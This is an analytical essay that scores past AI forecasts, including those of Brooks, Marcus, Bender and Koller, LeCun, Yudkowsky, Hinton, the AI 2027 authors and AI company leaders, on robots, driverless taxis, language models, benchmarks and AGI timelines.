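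The outcomes below come from two updates by Brooks, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) and *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), the second of which he posted in July.

| Prediction | No earlier than | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab demonstration of a robot that carries a package from a van to inside the front door | 2025 | None | Right |
| Lab demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | None by July 2026 | Right |
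| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo served 5 cities in 2025 and planned 10 for 2026 | Almost certainly right |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task | Almost certainly right |
| A driverless taxi service in one major city, with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points | 2032 | Waymo offers something close in San Francisco, with remote human help | Disputed |

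The last row is the clearest case in which AI may have reached a milestone before Brooks's date. He admits that Waymo's service, which arrived eight years before that date, looks and feels like the one he predicted. He doesn't count it because remote workers advise the cars when they get stuck. During a power cut in December 2025, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but they sent so many requests for human confirmation at once that waiting cars blocked intersections.

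Brooks is right that this falls short of full autonomy. But his 2018 entry doesn't mention remote help, and it sets the standard at what Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already do. Someone scoring the published wording would probably mark it wrong. His better defense is that the 2018 post defined its milestones as sustainable businesses, not demonstrations. In January 2023 he called self-driving taxis "decades away from profitability" (Slashdot, *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions, Makes New Ones on Crypto, Metaverse, Robots*). That claim is still open.

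Industry executives did far worse. Brooks tracks 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Of the 18 that had come due by the end of 2025, none had come true by his strict definition.

The format of his predictions also helps his record, because a "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event happens too soon. Of the 18 entries in Brooks's 2018 table on cars, 17 have no latest date. He predicted, for example, that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. The share in 2025 was below 8.5%, so the prediction is safe, although he now says he was far too optimistic. In the one entry with a latest date, he predicted that a major city would ban human drivers from a sizable area by 2031, and in July he described that prediction as "in grave danger".

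Brooks's caution about robots is more impressive because many experts expected faster progress, including the AI researchers who answered the 2016 survey question about folding laundry. He argued that tasks a small child finds easy, such as climbing unfamiliar stairs or opening an unfamiliar door, would stay very hard for machines. He thinks today's developers train robots on the wrong data because it leaves out the forces a body feels when it touches things. He also has a commercial interest, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and many of the firms he criticizes build robots with legs.

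### Brooks on language models

Brooks predicted in 2018 that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that someone had already published papers about it. He counts large language models as fulfilling this prediction, since ChatGPT became a sensation in 2023 and the key paper dates from 2017. He also says he was lucky with the date and had no idea the next big thing would be language models. At the start of 2023 he still thought it might be neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with programs that follow explicit rules.

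Calling the prediction even a partial success is generous, because language models are a form of deep learning. In 2018, a commenter whom Brooks addressed as "Yann", apparently LeCun, objected that deep learning was "simply not going away" and compared it to the heat engine, an idea that outlived the steam engine. Brooks replied that he had meant only that the excitement would move on to something else.

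Another statement Brooks made in 2018 has proved less accurate. He expected AI to consist of "point solutions for a long, long time to come", meaning separate systems for separate tasks. That remains true of robots, but a single language model can now write software, translate and prove theorems.

He may have graded his forecast about conversation too strictly. He predicted that an agent that kept long-term context and avoided repetitive patterns would be in use by 2025, and he marks this as too optimistic because language models lack a lasting memory of events. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory of earlier conversations in 2024, so a more lenient judge could count the forecast as at least partly correct.

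Brooks says he was forecasting the speeds of several things, including new research ideas, hype and large-scale deployment, and that people go wrong by assuming these speeds are all the same. His reasoning about deployment could have led him to expect chatbots to spread quickly. In 2018 a reader asked why driverless cars should not spread as quickly as smartphones had. Brooks answered that phones could work alongside what people already had, while driverless cars would compete for street space. Chatbots were even easier to adopt than phones, because people could use them on computers they already owned.

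In January 2024 he told readers to get their thick coats because another AI winter "may" be "just around the corner" (quoted in Hiltzik, 2024, *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*). AI capabilities were still improving quickly nearly three years later, but the warning can't be scored because he said only that a winter "may" come. His newest forecast, for 2026 through 2035, is that useful language models will need other software around them "to keep them boxed in". He already sees real progress of this kind in coding assistants. The forecast has no measurable threshold, so it will be harder to grade than his dated forecasts about taxis.

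### Marcus on reliability

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks handle unfamiliar situations badly and need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols. He also worries about AI advancing rapidly without matching progress in aligning it with human values, so he is not a risk skeptic in every sense.

Marcus published 25 predictions for 2025, 17 with high confidence, 6 with medium and 2 with low. In *Review of past predictions*, he said with high confidence that AGI would not arrive, that language models would continue to invent facts and make reasoning errors, and that AI agents would be unreliable outside narrow uses. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct.

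Outside evidence supports the prediction about agents. Newport found in *Why Didn't AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that agents fell well short of expectations for work other than programming. In one case, ChatGPT's agent tried for fourteen minutes to choose an item from a drop-down menu and failed.

If "high confidence" meant 90%, getting 16 of 17 predictions right would give Marcus an excellent Brier score of 0.06. But the predictions were easy. In nine of the 17, he predicted that something would "continue", including copyright lawsuits and light US regulation, and anyone who expected little change in a single year would have scored well. He left his medium-confidence predictions out of the count, including one that 2025 "could well be" the year when the valuations of major AI companies began to fall. OpenAI's valuation instead rose from a little over $150 billion to $500 billion by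 October.

Marcus wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", because he had doubted that OpenAI could raise another large round of funding. He also conceded that AI-generated misinformation had done less harm than he had feared. He made a larger mistake when he scorned Eric Schmidt's forecast about mathematics.

Marcus has done best against people who promised too much. In June 2022, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, challenged Musk to bet on his claims about AGI. In 2024, Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025, and Marcus offered to bet against that too in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Musk accepted neither bet, and his date passed without such an AI. Marcus limited his own claim in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, allowing that AI might do some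 of the things on his lists by the end of 2025, but not all of them.

Marcus and Scott Alexander disagreed about whether making language models larger would fix their mistakes. Alexander thought it would, and wrote a 2022 post on the subject, *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs* (listed in Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Gary Marcus*). According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 228*, Marcus protested that he had never said GPT's performance "proves" anything about the whole approach. Similarly, in his review he expects AI to solve factual accuracy and reasoning someday, and says only that current techniques have not been adequate.

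Which techniques succeeded is open to dispute. In 2022 Marcus predicted that simply making language models larger would stop producing worthwhile gains. The systems that later solved famous mathematics problems also learned by trial and error, wrote and ran code, and used programs that check proofs, so he can reasonably call them partly symbolic, the kind of hybrid he had recommended. But language models remained at their center, and readers who took his warnings to mean that the technology was near its limit would have badly underestimated later progress.

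### The bet on ten tasks

On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, sort the tasks by the level of human ability they require:

| Human level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; follow a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn a new video game within hours |
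| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The very best | Write Pulitzer-level books; write Oscar-level screenplays; make Nobel-level discoveries; convert published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Brundage risks $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. At those odds, someone in Brundage's position who cared only about the money would need to be about 91% sure of winning to take the bet. The actual stakes are lower, because both men will donate their share whatever happens, and the winner chooses where the loser's money goes. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus favored Marcus by 83% to 17% (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*).

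Marcus also predicted that no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. The blogger jessicata, who collects and grades AI predictions every year, judged this correct. She thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task, but not four of the ten. A commenter replied that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could probably do the coding task as well, which would bring the total to two and still leave Marcus's prediction correct.

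The outlook for 2027 is less clear. Progress on proofs has been fast. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that by the summer of 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checkable proofs. An OpenAI model later converted the Navier–Stokes proof into that form too. The bet is stricter in one way, because the AI must convert other people's proofs from 20 papers in different areas of mathematics and succeed with all 20.

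Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks. Even if AI does everything else, it must therefore succeed at one or more of the books, the screenplays and the discoveries for him to win. One reader told Marcus that these three tasks verged on superintelligence and that he had got a good deal.

The Navier–Stokes proof may be Brundage's best evidence so far, but the judges might not regard a mathematical proof as a "paradigm-shifting" scientific discovery. They could also reject it because OpenAI's effort cost millions of dollars, while the bet suggests a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task. A cheaper result could still arrive before the deadline.

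### Independent scoring of Marcus

The largest attempt to grade Marcus, davegoldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, covers 2,218 claims from the 474 posts Marcus had published since May 2022. Claude and ChatGPT judged the claims against evidence up to 2 March 2026. Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims they could check, and he did best on specific technical criticisms.

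In a discussion copied on frontpage, readers objected to the method because language models had graded claims about language models and no human had verified the verdicts. The project's creator conceded that this was a real weakness, but said that the two models agreed about the clearest groups of claims. Both rated Marcus as reliable on security flaws and unreliable on predictions that the AI bubble would burst.

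Counting every claim equally also gives minor claims as much weight as important ones. Marcus often repeats himself, and saying correctly a hundred times that chatbots make mistakes should not count as a hundred successful forecasts. Another reader accused him of combining claims that nobody disputes with an undated prediction of a crash. The count also stops in March 2026, before AI's biggest results in mathematics.

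The prediction of a crash became more plausible in November 2026, when Marcus reported a $2.5 trillion fall in the markets and wrote that the bubble "may finally have popped". A lasting collapse would support his view of the industry's finances, but it would not show he was right about what AI can do, because investors can lose money on a technology that works.

### What text cannot teach

In their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate their messages from statistical patterns alone, having never seen the things they write about. Then one of them writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would fail to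 give a useful answer, because that requires connecting words to real objects.

In an appendix, they gave the bear message to GPT-2, an early language model, and got useless answers. GPT-2 also failed to complete "Three plus five equals", and they wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any language model trained on text alone.

The arithmetic claim was already wrong when they presented the paper in July 2020. OpenAI had described GPT-3 in May. After seeing a few examples, its largest version got every two-digit addition in a test right, and about 80% of three-digit additions. The developers searched its training text for 2,000 of the three-digit problems and found only 17, so it had not simply memorized the answers. The claim about the bear message held up longer, but by late 2022 ChatGPT could give sensible advice about bears and sticks. ChatGPT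 is a less clean test, since OpenAI had also trained it on people's ratings of its answers.

In *The AI Con*, her 2025 book with the sociologist Alex Hanna, Bender still argues that language models produce text without understanding it. No test result can refute her if she defines understanding as something text alone could never provide. But the paper used the bear and the sum as examples of tasks that language models would fail because they lacked understanding, and later models could do both. The paper's argument may still be right about meaning, but it failed as a guide to what language models would be able to do.

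LeCun made a similar claim on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. His example was that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," he said, and he concluded that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, ChatGPT was correctly saying that the object would move. Its main training text ended in 2021, so it could not have learned the answer from people discussing the podcast.

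He wrongly assumed that a model can learn a fact only if some text states it. Many sentences about trays, carts and moving furniture imply that objects move with whatever supports them, and a model can combine these hints to learn it.

LeCun still believes that physical skill is hard to learn from text. On the same podcast in March 2024, he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from its training text. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company whose models learn about the physical world from video and other sensory data. The slow progress of household robots fits his belief, but it is a weaker claim than the one he made in 2022, which anyone could test by typing a question to a model.

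### Two changes of mind

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, is known for his long record of winning public bets. After ChatGPT earned a D on his labor economics midterm in January 2023, he bet Matthew Barnett that no AI would be able to get A's on five of six of his exams by the end of January 2029.

In March, the newly released GPT-4 earned an A on the same midterm, so most of the change for which Caplan had allowed six years happened in two months. GPT-4 also got an A on a new exam, which made it less likely that it had simply seen the answers in its training data. "AI enthusiasts have cried wolf for decades," Caplan wrote. "GPT-4 is the wolf." One exam could not settle the bet, which covers six, but Caplan will probably lose now that AI has solved problems that defeated mathematicians for generations.

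Hofstadter took longer to change his mind, and the change affected him more deeply. In a January 2018 article in *The Atlantic*, he tested Google Translate and found it lacking in "understanding". He gave it an English sentence about a couple who own two of everything, "his car and her car". The French version repeated *sa voiture*, which can mean "his car" or "her car", so the contrast disappeared. His criticism of that program was accurate, but later language models usually preserve the contrast. Hofstadter accepted that machines might someday translate well, but he thought that was far off.

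He reported a similar test of GPT-3 in *The Economist* in June 2022. When asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, the model answered that they eat toast and fruit. He described it as clueless about its own cluelessness. His examples were real, but they showed how GPT-3 behaved when the prompt didn't indicate that a question might be nonsense. Other users had already found that it could reject absurd questions if the prompt allowed it to. GPT-4, released nine months later, usually identified such questions as absurd without that instruction.

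By the middle of 2023 Hofstadter had changed his mind. In an interview that summer he described seeing his core beliefs collapse as "a very traumatic experience". He had always thought that machines could match human intelligence in principle, but the goal had seemed too distant to worry about. Then machines acquired one supposedly unreachable ability after another, from chess and Go to translation and conversation. He was especially surprised because he had believed that thought depends on loops, in which a system's activity feeds back into itself. Signals in the neural networks behind conversational AI mostly travel in one direction, and he had not expected such networks to produce anything like deep thinking.

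Hofstadter changed his mind about the danger of AI as well as its pace, and now fears that it will soon be as far beyond people as people are beyond cockroaches. Caplan, who was impressed by the same model in the same year, had bet Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2017 that AI would not end the world by 2030. He paid $100 in advance and will get back $200, adjusted for inflation, if he is right.

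## Risk proponents and company leaders

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who took the other side of Caplan's bet, has been forecasting technological catastrophe since the 1990s, and several of his dates have passed. Geoffrey Hinton, the heads of three AI companies, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, also expected fast progress and made claims specific enough to check. All of them set at least one date too early, some by months and others by many years.

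### Yudkowsky's early dates

In 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay arguing that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone and that people could at best "die with dignity". It frightened many readers, partly because he had helped to found the study of AI risk and had probably thought about it for longer than anyone else. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, replied that Yudkowsky's forecasting record cancels out these reasons for trusting him more than other researchers. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, describes two forecasts that clearly failed:

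- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". He expected people to destroy the planet with it unless superintelligent AI came first.
- In 2001 he expected his small team at the Singularity Institute to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

Yudkowsky later said that he had started from a guess of about 2008 to 2015 and widened the range until an arrival outside it seemed unlikely. The wider range was meant to be cautious, but it still ended too early.

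Garfinkel's third example is Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky argued that an AI would probably improve itself so fast that it would far surpass everything else.

Yudkowsky expected this leap to take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", as quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. He pictured a small team building "a brain in a box in a basement" with a few deep insights and little computing power. Hanson thought computing power and accumulated content mattered more.

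Yudkowsky's picture of the basement team looks wrong, since large companies have built the leading AI systems with enormous amounts of computing power and data. Hanson's record has flaws too, since he praised the Cyc project. Whether AI will make a sudden leap is still an open question. Garfinkel wrote in 2022 that many researchers no longer found the arguments for one compelling, but by November 2026 several forecasters expected AI to take over its own development within about a year.

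Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky. After a long discussion, he conceded that he had not properly defended his main claim, about how much weight Yudkowsky's estimates deserve. He still thought Yudkowsky had a bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions. He did not think Yudkowsky's youth excused the nanotechnology forecast, because few 20-year-olds decide that a technology will soon kill everyone and then found an organization to prevent it.

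Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, answered that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone doing groundbreaking work, since people who never make big claims have no failures to list. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but wanted readers to correct for this and still give his views substantial weight. If Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind his research and everyone else in the field is 10% sure, a reader who halves Yudkowsky's figure and gives it 30% of the weight arrives at about 20% (0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1). That is about twice the field's figure, which Ngo considered a small difference compared with the other uncertainties in funding such research.

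Another commenter thought the stakes were much larger, because preventing a deadly pandemic helps humanity survive in only one case in 10,000 if AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, but keeps more than half its value if that chance is below 50%. This is a good reason not to adopt Yudkowsky's stated confidence, but Ngo had already proposed lowering that confidence.

AI Forecast Ledger credits Yudkowsky with correctly predicting that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal. He did better than Christiano in their bet, but both had thought the medal unlikely.

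### Hinton on radiologists

Hinton made his best-known forecast in 2016, seven years before he became a public voice on AI risk. He said "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years.

AI Forecast Ledger reports that the number of US radiologists instead grew 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and that there is still a shortage. The supply would grow another 25.7% by 2055 under a projection published in 2025, but the shortage would continue.

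These figures show that Hinton's advice was bad, but not whether his forecast was wrong. He predicted how well deep learning would perform, while the Ledger graded him on whether radiologists lost their jobs. Even if a program read scans better than a person, hospitals could still need radiologists for their other work. Hinton's mistake was to assume that automating the task would eliminate the job, and if medical schools had followed his advice, the shortage would be worse today. He was speaking as a machine learning researcher about another profession, so the episode is weak evidence of how well people worried about AI catastrophe make forecasts.

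### A scenario for 2026, written in 2021

Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote the most plausible account he could of the following year, then continued the story from there, year by year. Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, graded 35 predictions from the first three years:

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
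|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 |

Spicer added up the last two columns incorrectly, giving totals of 8 and 6. The share of predictions that were fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as expected for more distant years. Predictions about technology were more accurate than those about society, and Spicer thought Kokotajlo had, if anything, underestimated AI's abilities. The month Kokotajlo published his essay, the paid forecasters in Steinhardt's contest began making predictions, and those for mathematics proved far too low.

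Spicer spent about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo's. Spicer listed as one of the most impressive predictions that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models, but Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger ones.

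Collier went through the essay with Kokotajlo and found it "frighteningly accurate". Kokotajlo had written that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about running them longer, in "bureaucracies" of cooperating copies, which resemble today's AI agents. He predicted American restrictions on chip sales to China for 2024, but they came in 2022. He also expected AI assistants to become popular in 2026 without visibly affecting economic growth.

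Kokotajlo's largest error was about propaganda. He expected AI to make persuasion and censorship so effective that political groups would retreat to separate internets. He also thought new factories would end the chip shortage in 2024, and that companies would train agents on games such as Diplomacy. He told Collier that he had "basically missed" on propaganda, but added that its effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing, which would make the forecast impossible to score.

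Kokotajlo says he worked out the obvious next uses of existing technology. A model that predicts text can be trained to write it, then to write notes to itself while solving a problem, and then to work with other copies. He thinks he was lucky to get the years right.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander compares Kokotajlo's essay to "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years after it. Alexander helped write Kokotajlo's next scenario.

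### *AI 2027* and the pace multiplier

The AI Futures Project published that scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In the story, AI at a fictional company called OpenBrain takes over programming in early 2027, then improves itself and far surpasses people by about the end of the year. In the ending the authors considered more likely, AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. Lifland explained the choice of year in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026). When the team began drafting in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027. By publication, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The team kept 2027 because changing the year would have required a lot of rewriting, and everyone on the team still thought 2027 was at or near the most likely year.

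The most likely year in a forecast can come well before the median. If a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and 5% in each year from 2030 to 2040, then 2027 is the most likely year, but the median is the end of 2030, when the total reaches 50%. The forecaster also thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI will not arrive in 2027.

To grade a scenario like this, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate a pace multiplier for each prediction. In its simplest form, it is:

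pace = (actual value − starting value) / (forecast value − starting value)

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, illustrates the calculation. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, the best score was 72% at the start, and the scenario predicted it would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. The score rose 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, so progress was about 0.19 times as fast as predicted (2.5 / 13), even though the forecast score was off by only 10.5 points.

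Over such a short period, a single release can change the result. The best model at the end of 2025 scored 80.9%. If it had come out six months earlier, the pace would have been 0.68.

Revenue grew faster than the scenario predicted, but the leading company's valuation rose more slowly. The last row comes from Todd.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
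| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. That figure depends on how they combined 15 predictions, seven of which were about computing power. The simple average of all 15 was 75%, and the median was 84%. They instead averaged within each category first, which gave 58% to 66%, because they thought computing power was a weaker indicator of progress than AI's abilities.

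The scenario's year of runaway self-improvement starts 21 months after publication and ends after about 32. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would start after 32 months and end after 49, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. An expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff moved the period further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

An error in a published graph makes one of the most important measures hard to judge. The graph showed how quickly the length of programming tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time would grow if the scenario came true. AI progressed at 0.66 of the pace shown by that curve, which would mean the forecast was much too fast. But the group acknowledged, after a critic pointed out the error, that the curve didn't match its own model. Measured against a typical run of the model, the pace was 1.04, which would mean the forecast was almost exactly right.

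The authors graded themselves, although they chose the less flattering way to average. They had more room to be generous when judging the story's text. One reader objected that "frequently updated" models could mean anything from daily retraining to a new release every few months. The authors also admitted clear mistakes, such as putting the leading company three to nine months ahead when the real gap was two months at most.

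By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the estimated pace higher, at 70% to 90%, and used 75% for their calculations in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Part of the increase may have come from dropping older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores on which the scenario had done badly. But they also dropped some predictions about computing power, which had mostly been on pace, so the net effect is unclear.

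AI 2027 predicted politics less accurately than technology. In the scenario, China merges its AI companies' efforts in mid-2026, but AI Futures Project found no sign of this. Real companies also had weaker security than OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional leading AI company. The largest numerical error was an overestimate of how much the public would care about AI, which respondents to AI Digest's survey also overestimated.

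Todd still considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Another prominent forecast of fast progress, the 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The one it rates as wrong is that freely available models would fade.

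### Later dates, then much earlier ones

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published or reconstructed their median forecasts from past years for when AGI would arrive. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every mental task. The table draws on AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) and, for the last row, on the group's April update.

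| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's 2018 date is a rough inference from the 30% chance he gave to human-level AI by 2040. Lifland's earlier forecasts gave late dates partly because he assumed that people working on AI safety were biased toward early ones. He began to change his mind in 2022, after badly underestimating AI progress in Steinhardt's contest.

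Both men moved their dates later during 2025, even though AI was improving faster than before. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives a possible reason. The length of programming tasks that AI could complete had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024. But Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for a much larger jump, to tasks that take people eight hours, and that had not happened. Kokotajlo largely agreed and moved his median to the end of 2029. Lifland also corrected errors in the group's model and took account of a trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools.

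Newspapers then reported that the group had pushed back its forecast of doomsday. Several compared the old most likely year, 2027, with a new median, which exaggerated the change. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years.

The group moved its forecasts earlier again in April 2026, after coding agents improved faster than it expected. AI Futures Project reports that Lifland's median forecast for fully automated coding went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had assumed that AI would need to handle tasks that take people three years before it could replace programmers. He cut this to one year because a new Claude model impressed him.

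The largest change came in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level reached five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. They all now expected AI to outperform a team of the best human researchers in 2027, and gave AGI, as defined above, a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

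Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. If METR is right, forecasters known for expecting AI too soon had badly underestimated the speedup. Changing a forecast after such a surprise is reasonable, but two reversals in under two years suggest that the group's medians, often stated to the month, were far less certain than they looked.

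The new evidence isn't firm either. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for the overall acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues warned that they had written quickly and might have made errors. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, but that many people remain skeptical. The forecasts will be hard to score if they fail, because they assume nobody deliberately slows AI down.

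### Company leaders

Heads of AI companies have made some of the boldest short-term predictions. AI Forecast Ledger marks three of them as missed:

| Leader | Prediction | When made | Deadline | Deadline if it takes three times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | September 2026 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents join the workforce | January 2025 | End of 2025 | End of 2027 |
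| Elon Musk, xAI | AI is smarter than any human | April 2024 | End of 2025 | About April 2029 |

The last column applies a rule from Todd, who found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. He writes that anyone who assumed that what the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well". That corresponds to a pace multiplier between one third and 1, a range that includes the estimates for *AI 2027*.

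Todd worked out the rule after the fact, from 18 months of events, and it may not suit longer forecasts. It is also lenient toward leaders. Musk's claim was plainly wrong at the end of 2025, but under the rule it would not count as a serious failure until 2029.

The other two claims are harder to grade because of their wording. Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant, and the share written by AI differs greatly between an AI company and the rest of the economy. Altman wrote only that agents "may" join the workforce. Newport found that agents mostly disappointed outside programming in 2025. Programmers adopted them quickly, though. AI Futures Project reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached $2.5 billion in annualized revenue by early February 2026, nine months after its release.

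All three men had a commercial reason to predict fast progress. Their companies needed to raise very large sums, and investors pay more for a technology that they expect to transform the economy soon. Predicting that AI will write most code also helps sell a coding product. These incentives should push forecasts toward early dates, which fits the three misses.

Company leaders see unreleased models and decide how much to spend on the next ones, so they can help make their own forecasts come true. Demis Hassabis's forecast on the Millennium problems came closer than those of thousands of researchers with less to gain. The AI Futures Project gives some weight to company researchers who expect automated AI research soon, because if nobody inside the companies expected it, that would be a strong reason for doubt. But Kokotajlo told Collier that Amodei and a few others at OpenAI and Anthropic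 had been too bullish, since they had expected AGI by early 2026.

Anthropic has also predicted powerful AI by early 2027, a forecast that is still open. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that some of the company's statements imply a probability above 50%, while others are less definite. The post expected events to clearly refute the prediction by mid-2027, and said AI might by then be speeding up research engineering at the leading companies about twofold. METR's November estimate that AI sped up overall progress by 1.7 times suggests a larger effect months earlier, because that takes much more than making engineers twice as productive.

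## Does a forecaster's field predict accuracy?

Forecasters who expected fast progress and those who expected little have both been badly wrong, and many research communities include both kinds. The table lists the main cases. "Too early" means people expected AI to do something sooner than it did, and "too late" means they expected it later than it happened.

| Community | Forecast made | Kind of question | Error | Size of error |
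|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, public statements | Before 2000 | Human-level AI | Too early | At least 38 years (median date 1988) |
| Chess champion (Kasparov) | 1988 | Board game | Too late | At least 12 years |
| Chess-machine engineers | 1990 | Board game | Too early | 5 years |
| An astrophysicist and a Go programmer | 1997, 2014 | Board game | Too late | Expected about five times the actual wait |
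| Futurist (Kurzweil) | 1999 | Technology in 2019 | Mostly too early | About 65% of ratings "false" or "weakly false" |
| AI safety researcher (Yudkowsky) | 2001 | AI that surpasses humans | Too early | At least 6 years past the end of his range |
| AI researchers, survey | 2016 | Narrow tasks | About right in total | Expected about 9 of 32 by 2023; AI did 10 |
| Car-industry executives | By 2017 | Driverless cars | Too early | None of 18 forecasts came true on time |
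| Roboticist (Brooks) | 2018 | Robots and driverless taxis | Mostly right | One disputed date, 8 years too late |
| Linguists (Bender and Koller) | 2020 | Limits of language models | Too pessimistic | AI did both test tasks within about 2.5 years |
| Paid forecasters on Hypermind | 2021 | Benchmarks | Mostly too late | MATH score of 12.7% forecast, 50.3% achieved |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Benchmarks and the Olympiad | Too late | Gave the actual results a 9.7% chance on average |
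| AI experts | 2022 | Benchmarks and the Olympiad | Too late | Gave the actual results a 24.6% chance on average |
| AI researchers, survey | 2022 | Narrow tasks | Too late | Gave eight of nine early successes under 10% |
| AI Digest respondents | 2024–25 | Benchmarks | Slightly too late on four of five | Progress at 0.8 to 1.7 times the forecast pace |
| AI Digest respondents | 2024–25 | AI company revenue | Too low | About half the actual figure |
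| AI researchers, survey | 2024 | Famous mathematics problem | Too late | About 28 years |
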